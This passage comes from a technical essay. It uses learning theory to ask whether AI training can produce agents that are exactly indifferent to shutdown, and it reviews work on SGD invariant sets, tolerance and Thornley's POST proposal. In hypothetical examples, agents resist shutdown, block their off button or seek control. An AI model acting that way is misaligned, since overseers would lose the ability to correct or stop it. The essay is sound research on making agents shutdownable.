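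The assumption of equal noise in all directions fails on some null sets. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies *invariant sets*, which are sets of weights that SGD never leaves once it is inside. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. If all of a neuron's weights are zero and its activation function passes through the origin, the neuron receives no updates and stays dead. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 invariant sets of the dead kind and 9,900 of the identical kind, all with zero volume.

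SGD can also be drawn towards such a set from outside. Suppose θ is the distance to the set and the noise is proportional to θ, so that it vanishes on the set. If θ goes up by 50% and then down by 50%, it ends at 75% of its original value. Repeated proportional noise therefore shrinks θ in a typical run, even if the ups and downs average out. If the loss alone makes θ grow at rate μ and the noise has strength ζ, the logarithm of θ changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2. For a one-dimensional model of SGD with an invariant set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues proved that the set attracts nearby runs if

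L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and doesn't if the sum is negative. L″(0) is the curvature of the loss, and D″(0) measures how fast the noise grows away from the set. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

The curvature can be negative, so SGD can settle at a peak of the loss. In one example, the loss is ¼(θ² − μ)², with two minima at ±√μ and a peak at 0. When the noise is strong enough (ζ² above 2μ), the long-run distribution puts all its probability on the peak, whereas a posterior with plenty of data would concentrate at the two minima. The tempered posterior never puts positive probability on a single point like this, because its derivation assumes noise that doesn't vanish.

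The one-weight agent meets the attraction condition if its training target, normally 0, has a fresh random error at each step. The noise in its updates is proportional to the slope of f, which is zero at w = 1 but not at w = −1. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the step size is 0.001.

| How the weight is chosen | Near −1 | Near 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 10,000 examples | 3% | 97% | Typically 0.007 near −1 and 0.005 near 1 |
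| Gradient descent, no errors | 42% | 58% | Tends to 0 at both, but slowly at 1 |
| Gradient descent, random errors in the target | 42% | 58% | Keeps fluctuating by about 0.13 near −1, tends to 0 near 1 |

With random errors, the gap of a typical run near w = 1 eventually halves about every 11,000 steps. So noise makes the degenerate solution more precise and the other less precise, but it doesn't move runs from one to the other, because the slope of f is also zero at the peak, w = −1/3, and the noise fades there. If the errors had a standard deviation above about 17, the peak would attract nearby runs, which would end with a gap of about 1.19.

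Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted two neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than 10% of their size, and a neuron as dead if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer. After training, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates usually left fewer independent ones. The effect of batch size was less regular than expected from the formula for D. Keeping the learning rate high for longer also reduced the number of independent neurons and improved test accuracy once the rate was lowered.

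These measurements show that trained weights gather near particular null sets, but a 10% threshold is too coarse to show that any two neurons became exactly equal. The attraction may also be temporary, because the noise weakens when the learning rate drops, and the same set can then start to repel the weights. Weights that are already very close to the set take a long time to move away.

### Getting closer without arriving

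Attraction to a null set may seem to conflict with Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's theorem that finite training almost never reaches one. The two-weight toy agent, whose gap is ab − 6, shows why there is no conflict. Suppose its target has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let r be the difference between ab and the target at a given step. A step of size η takes a to a − 2ηrb and b to b − 2ηra, so

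new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4η²r²) × old (a² − b²).

With η = 0.01, each step reduces the difference between a² and b² by about one part in 10,000 on average. After 100,000 steps, less than a ten-thousandth of the original difference remains, so the run approaches the null set where a² = b². But a step makes a nonzero difference exactly zero only if r is exactly 50 or −50, so a run that starts outside this set has probability zero of landing on it at any step. In the limit, the distribution of a² − b² becomes an atom at 0, although it has no atom after any finite number of steps.

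In a real computer, once a and b differ only in their last stored digits, rounding can make them equal, and from then on they receive the same updates.

This example also illustrates a result from *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) about networks whose weights can change continuously without changing the function, as a and b can while ab stays fixed. Plain gradient descent ends at a point that depends on where it started, but SGD drifts along the flat direction to a point where the noise in different weights balances. In the toy agent, the noise balances when a and b have the same size, so SGD ends with both near √6 or both near −√6. The posterior spreads along the whole curve ab = 6.

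The set that attracts the toy agent isn't the safe set, however. As long as the errors in the target continue, the gap keeps fluctuating by about 0.2, no matter how close a and b get. Noise favours the null sets on which it vanishes or balances, not null sets in general, so a defender of an exact design can rely on it only if the design's safe set is one of them.

Engineers can also weaken this attraction. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) argues that both weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and a learning rate that isn't vanishingly small can draw a network towards symmetric solutions. Because SGD can't escape these solutions, further training can only reduce the network's capacity. The suggested remedies are to remove the symmetry or to inject noise that doesn't vanish at these solutions. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model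 Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) developed a method that removes almost all of these low-capacity states without requiring the engineer to know the symmetry. They treat collapse into these states mainly as an obstacle to training, so an engineer might remove the attraction for reasons unrelated to safety.

Most of this theory is about SGD, but Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, also give conditions under which groups of neurons merge and stay close under Adam and its variant AdamW. For SGD, they prove that if the attraction condition holds around a set, the chance of leaving the surrounding region is at most q^α. Here q is the squared distance to the set divided by its value at the region's edge, and α, between 0 and 1, describes the strength of the attraction. If a pair of neurons is a tenth as far from the set as the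 edge is, q = 0.01, so its chance of leaving the region is at most 1% if α = 1 and 10% if α = ½.

Ramachandran and Sra measured their condition for AdamW in a transformer learning modular arithmetic, and it held at only 50% to 62% of checkpoints. The average movement was towards the invariant set at 63% to 74% of checkpoints, and bursts of instability repeatedly interrupted the merging. They also note that weights rarely become exactly zero. Neurons in this transformer therefore spent time near the invariant sets but were attracted to them only intermittently.

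### Where a particular run ends

Gradient descent can have a great many attracting sets, and tiny differences can decide which one a run approaches. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) trained a network with two neurons and four weights by gradient descent, with a very large step size and no random noise. Some runs moved chaotically while approaching the plane where the two neurons are identical. Their distance from this plane shrank by about 2% per step on average. The plane has zero volume in the four-dimensional weight space, but the set of starting points that lead to it has positive volume.

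These starting points are thoroughly mixed with others that lead elsewhere. Ly and Gong would have had to bring two nearby starting points nearly 10,000 times closer together to halve the chance that they end in different places. They found similar behaviour in VGG-12, an image classifier, trained on handwritten digits with half the labels corrupted. A grid of 65,025 starting points led to 1,772 different sets, distinguished by which neurons died. Near one starting point, changing the last stored bit of the weights changed the destination about 48% of the time.

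The posterior doesn't depend on a starting point, so it can at best predict how often training reaches each outcome across many runs. Networks trained from nearly identical starting points differed much less in their functions than in their weights, disagreeing on about 2.9% of test predictions. This variation might be tolerable for a design defined by choices, but it could matter a great deal for one defined by an exact value. Lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible but worsened training performance.

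*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data, and it lets researchers watch the network move from one solution to another. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) proposed in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the network moves from a region where it memorizes to a more degenerate one where it generalizes. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate peaked and then fell while accuracy on new examples climbed and accuracy on the training data hardly changed.

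The timing fits the idea that SGD, like the posterior, prefers a smaller λ, but the training also used weight decay, which could simplify the network by itself. The evidence that λ falls is the measured curve, because the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive don't establish it. For this network, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for the generalizing solution if all the hidden units are in use. These values aren't directly comparable, because the first range treats one layer of weights as frozen. Even if they were, the generalizing solution would have the smaller λ only if it used fewer than about 340 distinct units.

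Another of their results suggests that SGD doesn't reach the most degenerate solution. Networks of every width they tested learned the task, but the final λ grew in proportion to the width. If the wide networks had converged to a narrow network's solution, with their other units idle, λ should have stayed about the same by the paper's formula. Such a solution would be more degenerate, so a posterior with enough data should favor it, but training apparently didn't find it. Cullen and colleagues distinguish the learning coefficient, which ranks the regions, from the dynamics of training, which determine when, or whether, a network moves between them.

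### Levine's opposing staircases

As of September 2026, Levine says that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to SGD, and treats the connection between the two as an open problem. Levine adds that SGD and Bayesian learning are closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue have derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. But a shared derivation doesn't guarantee that the methods end up in the same place.

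Levine proposes building the bridge first for deep linear networks, whose training has an exact solution under suitable starting conditions. The task splits into independent patterns, or *modes*, and in a network with two layers the learned strength a of each mode follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is the mode's true strength and τ sets the time scale. A mode that starts near zero stays there for a while and then climbs quickly to s. Stronger modes climb first, so the loss comes down like a staircase. Each flat stretch is near a saddle point at which the network has learned only the strongest few modes.

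In the conjectured second staircase, some version of λ should rise as the loss falls, because the network is becoming more complex. Levine asks for a proof or a refutation. The first difficulty is defining λ at a saddle. The usual definition doesn't work there, because some nearby weights always have lower loss than the saddle, and their volume doesn't shrink to zero. One candidate Levine mentions counts the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below.

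For the toy agent, a deep linear network with a single mode, this candidate falls over training when it should rise. The loss, (ab − 6)², is 36 at the saddle a = b = 0. To stay within a small ε of 36, the product ab must be within about ε/12 of zero. The area of such weights near the saddle shrinks like ε ln(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. On the curve ab = 6, where training ends, the exponent is ½. With several modes, the candidate still can't exceed 1 at any saddle, because the loss crosses the saddle's value along a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. A rising staircase with more than small steps would therefore need a different definition. As a first numerical check, Levine suggests running Lau and colleagues' estimator of λ along a simulated staircase, since it can run at any weight setting.

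Even a full solution would describe training without noise, so it would leave out the attraction that Chen and colleagues found.

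## Whether training favours the exact property that safety needs

The null sets that attract noisy gradient descent are mostly sets where neurons have died or merged. Agents whose preference gap g is exactly 0 usually form a different null set, so evidence that training reaches the first kind isn't evidence that it reaches the safe one. Whether it does depends on how g enters the training objective. The loss may not depend on g, may reward a value slightly different from 0, or may have a feature that holds g at 0 even when the objective contains errors.

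### When the loss doesn't depend on the gap

Suppose the two-weight agent's task is to output ab = 6, with loss (ab − 6)², and its preference gap is now g = a − 2b, which the loss doesn't measure. Every point on the curve ab = 6 solves the task perfectly, but the gap is 0 at only two of them, (2√3, √3) and (−2√3, −√3). The whole curve has zero area, so we measure the safe part by its length instead, which is also zero because it consists of only two points.

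Critics can therefore repeat their argument inside the zero-loss set, because Mityagin's theorem applies there too. On a connected piece of that set without singular points, a real-analytic gap is zero either everywhere or only on a null set, where "null" now means having zero length, area or volume within that piece.

Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² almost constant. In the limit of small steps, a run ends with a gap of 0 only if a² − b² is exactly 9 at the start, which has probability zero for randomly drawn weights. Random errors in the training target make SGD drift to a = b, where the gap is −√6 or √6 (about ±2.4). This happens in every run, so the noise makes the agent predictably unsafe. If the gap were a − b, the same noise would bring it to 0.

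Weight decay can also determine properties that the data do not. Let the gap be a single weight w that affects nothing else. Weight decay adds cw² to the loss, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − 2ηc. With η = c = 0.01, 100,000 steps shrink the gap by a factor of about 500 million. By contrast, a Bayesian learner would start with the prior that corresponds to weight decay, a bell curve centred on 0. Since the data carry no information about w, its posterior for w would equal that prior after any number of examples.

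An agent's attitude to shutdown seems unlikely to be like this unused weight if the agent plans. Such an agent can usually achieve more by staying on, so if it predicts the results of its actions well, it will value staying on more highly than shutting down unless training corrects this. The weights that produce this preference then also help the agent do its job, so weight decay can't remove them without making it perform worse.

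The outcome may depend on choices unrelated to safety. In Levine's coin problem, the input encoding determines whether a linear policy learns to move right or to go to the coin, and the random starting weights make no difference. For networks of finite width, the probability of each outcome is unknown even with two hidden units.

### When the target is slightly off

Engineers who want an indifferent agent can add a penalty on the gap g to the loss. Ideally the penalty would be g², but in practice it may contain a small error δ, so that it becomes (g − δ)² and is minimized at g = δ. Even a perfect optimizer would then produce an unsafe agent.

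The relevant measure is now over training objectives. If δ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that the optimum is exactly 0 is zero. Replacing gradient descent with the posterior or using a different measure over weights wouldn't help, because any learner that fits the objective well ends up near δ.

The training method can introduce such an error by itself. Give the original toy agent, whose gap is ab − 6, a target of exactly 6 and some weight decay:

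(ab − 6)² + c(a² + b²)

For a given positive product p = ab, the penalty is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2cp. Minimizing (p − 6)² + 2cp gives p = 6 − c, so with c = 0.01 the gap is −0.01. Here weight decay moves the agent away from a safe value, although it brought the unused weight to one. An engineer could compensate by raising the target to 6 + c. In a large network, the right correction would be much harder to calculate, and any mistake would introduce a new δ.

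Errors can also come from people. Suppose n people each choose between keeping the agent on and shutting it down, and k of them choose to keep it on. If engineers fit the gap to these choices with the logistic loss, the best-fitting gap is ln(k/(n − k)), which is exactly 0 when the votes are tied. If each person is equally likely to choose either option, the probability of a tie is about 25% with 10 people, 8% with 100 and 2.5% with 1,000. More votes make the typical error smaller but also make an exact tie less likely. If 51% of the wider population would keep the agent on, the gap tends to 0.04 as votes accumulate.

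So a distribution over objectives can have an atom at 0. An engineer who writes 0 into the loss creates one for that part of the objective. But δ includes every influence on the gap, such as weight decay and the rewards for ordinary work. If even one of these influences has a continuous distribution and is independent of the others, it removes the atom.

### Kinks, constraints and symmetries

An exact value can survive errors in the objective if the loss has a kink at that value. Adding a penalty on the size of the gap gives

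(g − δ)² + 0.2|g|.

For a positive gap g, the slope of the loss is 2(g − δ) + 0.2. Just above g = 0, the slope is 0.2 − 2δ, which is positive if δ is below 0.1, so raising the gap from 0 increases the loss. Lowering it from 0 also increases the loss if δ is above −0.1. The optimum is therefore exactly 0 whenever δ is between −0.1 and 0.1. If δ is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about 68% of the time.

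| Loss | Best gap | Probability that it is exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (g − δ)² | δ | 0 |
| (g − δ)² + 0.2g² | δ/1.2 | 0 |
| (g − δ)² + 0.2\|g\| | 0 if \|δ\| ≤ 0.1, otherwise 0.1 closer to 0 than δ is | 68% |
| (g − δ)², with g not allowed below 0 | δ if δ is positive, otherwise 0 | 50% |

The smooth penalty 0.2g² shrinks the gap but never makes it exactly 0. The penalty's slope is 0 at g = 0, so even the smallest error outweighs it there.

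A kink makes 0 the best value for the gap, but plain gradient descent would keep jumping back and forth across 0, as it does with an L1 penalty on a single weight. Setting the gap to 0 by hand is harder than setting one weight to 0, because engineers would have to find a change to many weights that makes the gap exactly 0 and preserves the rest of the agent's behaviour.

Constraints can have the same effect as kinks. Draw a point uniformly from the square [−3, 3]² and move it to the nearest point of the smaller square [−1, 1]². Each coordinate has a 2/3 chance of starting outside [−1, 1], in which case it moves to −1 or 1. The point stays where it was with probability 1/9, lands on an edge but not a corner with probability 4/9, and lands on a corner with probability 4/9, even though the four corners have no area or length.

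If we replace the smaller square with a disc of radius 1, about 91% of the points land on its edge, but each point of the edge has probability zero. This is because only the points on one line land on a given point of the disc's edge, whereas every point from a region of area 4 lands on a given corner of the square. If the larger square represents the possible objectives and the smaller shape what the network can do, an exact design benefits only when the safe value is at a corner.

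Symmetry gives a weaker kind of protection. If the training objective is smooth and treats positive and negative gaps alike, exact indifference is a stationary point, where the slope is zero. But that point can be a peak between two minima. In the example from Chen and colleagues, SGD settles at the peak only when the noise is strong enough.

### Looking for corners in real networks

The best-studied candidates for such corners are *subnetworks*, weight settings at which some neurons are inactive. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, study them in networks with polynomial activation functions. They call a set of weights *critically exposed* if, for every target in some region, the set contains a stationary point, where the loss has zero slope. For a randomly chosen target, there is then a positive probability that the set contains a stationary point, even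 if the set has zero volume.

Shahverdi and colleagues prove that subnetworks of fully connected networks are critically exposed when the activation function is zero at zero, all incoming and outgoing weights of the inactive neurons are zero, and each layer keeps at least one active neuron. The inactive neurons receive no updates, so if the active neurons are at a stationary point of the smaller network's loss, the whole network is at a stationary point of its own loss.

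The opposite result holds for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole input. If such a network has a single filter per layer and a typical polynomial activation function of high enough degree, no lower-dimensional set defined by polynomial equations is critically exposed, as long as the set excludes weights that make the network output zero everywhere. Because the result depends on the architecture, this kind of geometry alone can't support a general claim that learning favours inactive neurons.

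A stationary point also does not have to be a minimum. For the toy agent, a = b = 0 is a stationary point for every target value of ab, but it is a saddle point unless the target is 0. Shahverdi and colleagues left open whether subnetworks are local minima for more than a negligible set of targets.

Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026) answer much of this question in *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?*, using *Voronoi cells*. The Voronoi cell of a function is the set of targets that are at least as close to it as to any other function the network can compute. In the picture of the two squares, the cell of a corner is the whole region diagonally beyond it. They also define a local version, the set of targets for which the function is a local minimum of the error. They then ask whether the local cells of a subnetwork's functions together fill a region of target space, as the corners' cells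 do.

Ribot and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, a function that a network with fewer hidden neurons can compute is a local minimum for the larger network only if it already equals the target. Their proof covers every nonconstant activation function. An idle neuron can become active again with any incoming weights and with outgoing weights of either sign, so the function can change in enough directions that at least one reduces the error.

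A single ReLU shows why the sign matters. If the gap is max(0, u) and the loss is (gap − δ)², the best gap is exactly 0 for every negative δ. With a second weight v, which can be negative, the gap becomes v · max(0, u) and can take any value. The best gap is then δ, and the atom at 0 disappears.

For deeper fully connected networks, Ribot and colleagues rule out this preference for an inactive neuron in any hidden layer whose activation function isn't a polynomial, provided that all the network's activation functions are analytic. The result covers common smooth functions such as GELU. For polynomial activations, they prove it only in certain cases, such as when the degree is high enough.

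They did find exceptions in a simplified form of attention without the softmax. When the layer reads several tokens but has a single output and the lowest possible rank, its function depends on a symmetric matrix with at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If the target requires two positive eigenvalues, the best available matrix can have a second eigenvalue of exactly 0, just as clipping to the small square moves a coordinate to exactly 1. Ribot and colleagues trained such a layer 30 times on a target with eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, starting from eigenvalues of 1 and −0.05. The second eigenvalue quickly became negligible relative to the first. It shrank more slowly with softmax attention.

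Shahverdi and colleagues offer their theorem as a geometric explanation of why networks lose neurons in training, and Kohn and colleagues interpret their own result on inactive and redundant neurons similarly. But Ribot and colleagues conclude that, with few exceptions, the explanation must be something else, such as the dynamics of training. Their stronger theorem supports this conclusion, and it is compatible with the earlier theorem because, as Shahverdi and colleagues note, noise can make even a saddle attractive.

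This removes one possible source of help for exact designs. In an ordinary fully connected network, even the null sets that training is known to approach are generally not corners of the set of functions the network can compute. A defender who wants a corner at g = 0 will probably have to build it into the loss or the architecture.

### Steering between equally good solutions

Engineers can also try to change the outcome through the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in different ways, and therefore generalize differently. It concludes that standard tests can't give enough assurance of safety, and that researchers need to understand how the structure of the data shapes the structure of the network. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*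 notes that networks with the same loss can give different outputs on the training data, and that even networks with the same outputs there can behave differently on other inputs.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which solution a network learns. They trained small transformers to decide whether strings of up to 40 brackets were properly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly: "Nested", which accepts only properly nested strings, and "Equal-Count", which accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only Nested rejects them.

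Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior favours those with a smaller learning coefficient λ, so Wang and Murfet looked for data that would change λ for one rule more than for the other. For each training string x, they estimated how much λ would rise at each solution if x got slightly more weight. They call these two numbers *susceptibilities*, χ_N(x) for Nested and χ_EQ(x) for Equal-Count. To favour Nested, their theory recommends adding weight to each string in proportion to

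χ_EQ(x) − χ_N(x),

provided that the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in size.

The strings with the most extreme differences followed recognizable patterns. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and they tend to close brackets too early. Both rules correctly reject all of these strings, so adding them to the data gives no direct evidence for either rule. For each type, Wang and Murfet made a dataset with many extra strings of that type and trained 100 new networks on it.

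| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, and by more for Nested | 49.7% |

With the extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. This is strong evidence that engineers can change which rule training finds without adding any examples on which the two rules disagree. The push towards Nested, presumably the rule someone building a bracket checker would want, was much less complete and didn't work as Wang and Murfet had planned. They suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes. They had replaced more than a third of the non-nested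 strings in one dataset and removed about two thirds of the originals in the other.

They also assume that SGD tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, and they call this a hypothesis. The experiment gives it some support, since the change in λ favoured Equal-Count in one dataset and Nested in the other, and the learned rules shifted in the same directions.

Choosing between two rules is easier than producing an exact value, because each rule already had a positive probability under the original data. Even the networks that had learned something like Nested didn't follow it exactly. Wang and Murfet used 30 earlier networks to help select their strings, and the most accurate of those networks was right on 91.5% of the omitted strings. An agent that was indifferent in 91.5% of situations would still have a reason to interfere with its button in the rest.

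Wang and Murfet used the same approach to control a circuit that helps a language model with 3 million parameters continue repeated phrases. The circuit barely formed when they gave no weight to the text most closely associated with it, and it formed earlier when they gave that text two or four times its usual weight. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, but they haven't shown that the method works at that scale or that it can control a property relevant to safety.

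### Whether degenerate solutions are safe

A solution isn't likely to be safe just because the posterior favours it, as the one-weight agent shows. Let its loss be f(w)², where f(w) = (w + 1)(w − 1)² is now its error at an ordinary task, and let its preference gap be w + 1. Both w = −1 and w = 1 solve the task, but only w = −1 is safe. The posterior still concentrates near w = 1, where the gap is about 2. If the gap were w − 1 instead, the same posterior would concentrate near the safe solution. The learning coefficients are the same in both versions because they depend on the loss, not the gap.

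Levine points out that nothing in the theory guarantees that the selected solution implements the intended behaviour instead of a shortcut that matches it on the training data and fails elsewhere. Researchers don't yet know whether a small λ even favours mechanisms people can understand. Levine poses this as an open problem for networks that add numbers modulo p, and the smallest interesting case, with p = 5 and nine hidden neurons, is unsolved.

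Wang and Murfet also suggest that a preference for simple solutions could explain some kinds of misalignment. If cheese is usually in the corner of a maze, "go to the corner" may be simpler to represent than "go to the cheese". The posterior can then put more weight on the first policy even if it earns slightly less reward. They speculate that the posterior might also favour seeking resources or control, because doing so is useful in many environments. An agent that learned to keep its options open in general would have a positive preference gap, and because that habit is simple, the preference for simplicity would work against the safety design.

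Thornley appeals to simplicity for the opposite purpose. Full alignment and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown are both complex, because they depend on what people want. Thornley argues that simpler conditions are easier to instil. One example is that an agent that always chooses X over Y and Y over Z should always choose X over Z. This is a reasonable argument for aiming at simple conditions, but it doesn't show that training will find the right one by default, because "prefer the longer life" is about as simple as "have no preference about length".

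Simplicity also doesn't make a tie robust to errors in the objective. Thornley's proposal deals with this by redefining a lack of preference between two options as choosing between them at random. Engineers can train an agent to do this by lowering its reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. The agent mustn't be able to see or remember its earlier choices, or it could alternate.

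In a simplified version of this method, the agent chooses twice between a long life and a short one, and picks the long one with probability p each time. It loses c units of reward if it makes the same choice twice, and an error in the rewards makes the long life worth e units more. Up to a constant, its expected reward is

2ep − c(p² + (1 − p)²),

which is highest at p = ½ + e/(2c). With c = 0.5 and no error, the agent chooses the long life half the time. With e = 0.1, it does so 60% of the time, so it misses the exact value of ½, just as the optimum of (g − δ)² misses 0. But it still chooses at random, and it will do so for any error smaller than c in either direction. The objectives that produce this property fill an interval, so it has a positive probability under any distribution of errors that gives that interval a positive probability.

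Random choice doesn't by itself make an agent safe. Thornley needs further conditions to show that such an agent won't sacrifice anything to change the time of its shutdown, and training must also instil those conditions. Thornley reports that the method worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents.

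## How close to exact a design has to be

A gap of exactly 0 has probability zero under every absolutely continuous distribution of gaps, but a gap between −0.1 and 0.1 may be likely. If a small nonzero gap is also safe, critics can't rely on the exact design having measure zero. They have to show that the safe set is small compared with the alternatives, or that training avoids it.

### The tolerance version of a design

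An exact design requires g(w) = 0. Its *tolerance version* requires only |g(w)| ≤ τ, where τ is the largest safe gap. A weight setting w has *strict slack* if |g(w)| < τ.

If the gap changes continuously with the weights, every setting with strict slack sits inside a small ball of safe settings. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the gap at some setting w₀ is 0.04, which leaves a slack of 0.06. Within some radius of w₀, the gap changes by less than 0.06, so every setting in that ball is safe. The ball has positive volume, and positive probability under a bell curve, so one setting with strict slack is enough to refute the measure-zero objection.

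If no setting puts g strictly below τ, the safe set can still have measure zero. For example, if g = 0.1 + w² and τ = 0.1, only w = 0 is safe. Raising τ to 0.11 makes every w from −0.1 to 0.1 safe.

The toy agent's gap is ab − 6, so a tolerance of 0.1 widens the curve ab = 6 into a thin strip. If a and b are standard normal, about 1 random draw in 13,000 lands in the strip. By contrast, the gradient descent run that starts at a = b = 2 with a step size of 0.01 enters the strip at step 13 and stays there, although its gap never reaches exactly 0.

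A positive volume can still be tiny, however. Suppose an agent has to be within tolerance in 1,000 situations, and a random network has an independent 10% chance of being within tolerance in each. The chance that it is within tolerance in all of them is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Real gaps are unlikely to be independent, since a network may compute many of them with the same weights. The earlier example of multiplied weights also showed how much the chance of a near miss depends on how a network computes its gap.

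### When a small gap is as bad as a large one

Critics can reply that an agent can act on even a weak preference. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility makes the same choice whether one option is better by 0.001 units or by 10.

Whether this matters depends on what interference costs. Suppose an action changes the chance of shutdown by δ and costs the agent c units of utility. The agent gains from the action if

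δ × |g| > c

and the change is in the direction it prefers. If c is 0, any nonzero gap is enough. Imagine a robot with two equally good ways to tidy a room, one of which leaves a box in front of its off button. If it values staying on by even 0.001 units more than being shut down, it will leave the box there every time, just as it would with a gap of 10. For choices like this the tolerance is 0, and the critics are right that a near miss is no better than a large one.

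Exact indifference doesn't solve the problem either. A robot with a gap of exactly 0 has no reason to avoid blocking the button, so it may do so by chance. With the correction that Soares and colleagues add to its utility, an agent won't give up anything to influence the button, but it may still influence the button when it loses nothing by doing so. Engineers could add a rule that breaks ties in favor of leaving the button alone, but that rule has no effect when the gap is 0.001. A small penalty for interfering would work in both cases.

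If c is positive, the agent leaves the button alone whenever |g| is at most c/δ. Since δ can't exceed 1, any gap no larger than c is safe. An aversion to tampering adds to c and so widens the tolerance. Thorstad thinks agents that care about human preferences are likely to have this aversion.

The agent will interfere with its shutdown if it gains more than it loses by doing so, and more capable agents will probably find ways to interfere that lose them less. The longer the agent could keep running, the more it can gain. Suppose each hour of running is worth 0.01 units more to the agent than an hour switched off, and it can get 1,000 extra hours by giving up 1 unit once. It would gain 10 units in total, so it will interfere. To prevent this, the difference in value can be at most 0.001 units per hour. Engineers can increase the agent's loss from interfering, for instance by guarding the button,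 but to know how small the difference must be, they would have to know which available method loses the agent the least.

### A lack of preference that survives improvements

Thornley avoids this calculation by dropping the tie, and instead proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two lives of different lengths. Lacking a preference again means choosing at random, while preferring X to Y means always choosing X.

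In the example of the fact-finding agent, complete preferences allowed at most 6 ties among the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. A POST agent lacks a preference in all 36 pairs, and it would still lack one if a life contained a thousand more facts. No utility function can represent these preferences, because if X is a short life, Y a long one and Y+ a better long one, X would need the same utility as both Y and Y+, even though Y+ has a higher utility than Y. So training doesn't have to bring a preference gap to 0.

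Agents in the real world usually choose between probabilities of different outcomes. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | If its life is short | If its life is long | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
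| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the two choices separately for each length of life, and allowing shutdown is better for both lengths. To conclude that the agent will allow shutdown, Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability from one to another. For example, someone who is happy to let a spinning wheel pick their ice cream has no reason to bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents of any kind to satisfy this premise. Together with POST, it implies what Thornley calls *neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths of life.

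Even a neutral agent is sure to allow shutdown only if resisting would leave it worse off, which Thornley states as a separate condition. For every way of resisting shutdown, there must be a way of allowing it that the agent likes at least as much for each possible length of life and more for at least one. The difference can be tiny. If resisting lost a thousandth of a paperclip for each length, a neutral agent would still allow shutdown, while the paperclip maximizer would resist even more readily. If resisting made no difference to the number of paperclips, a neutral agent could do either. If resisting produced more paperclips for every length of life, it would resist.

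### Training simple agents to choose at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to train for POST. The agents moved around a small grid and collected coins of different values. In the main example, a game ended after four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach the most valuable coin only in the longer game.

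Each agent played the same grid 64 times in a row, without being able to tell which game it was in. For a coin of value c in game i, the reward was

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier games in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length, and λ is 0.9. After four long games and no short ones, the factor before c/m is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long game and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy chooses each of the two lengths half the time and then collects as much as it can.

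They scored *neutrality* by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two lengths. (This measures random choice between lengths, which isn't the property Thornley derives from POST.) *Usefulness* was the average share of the available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
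|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Lower for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

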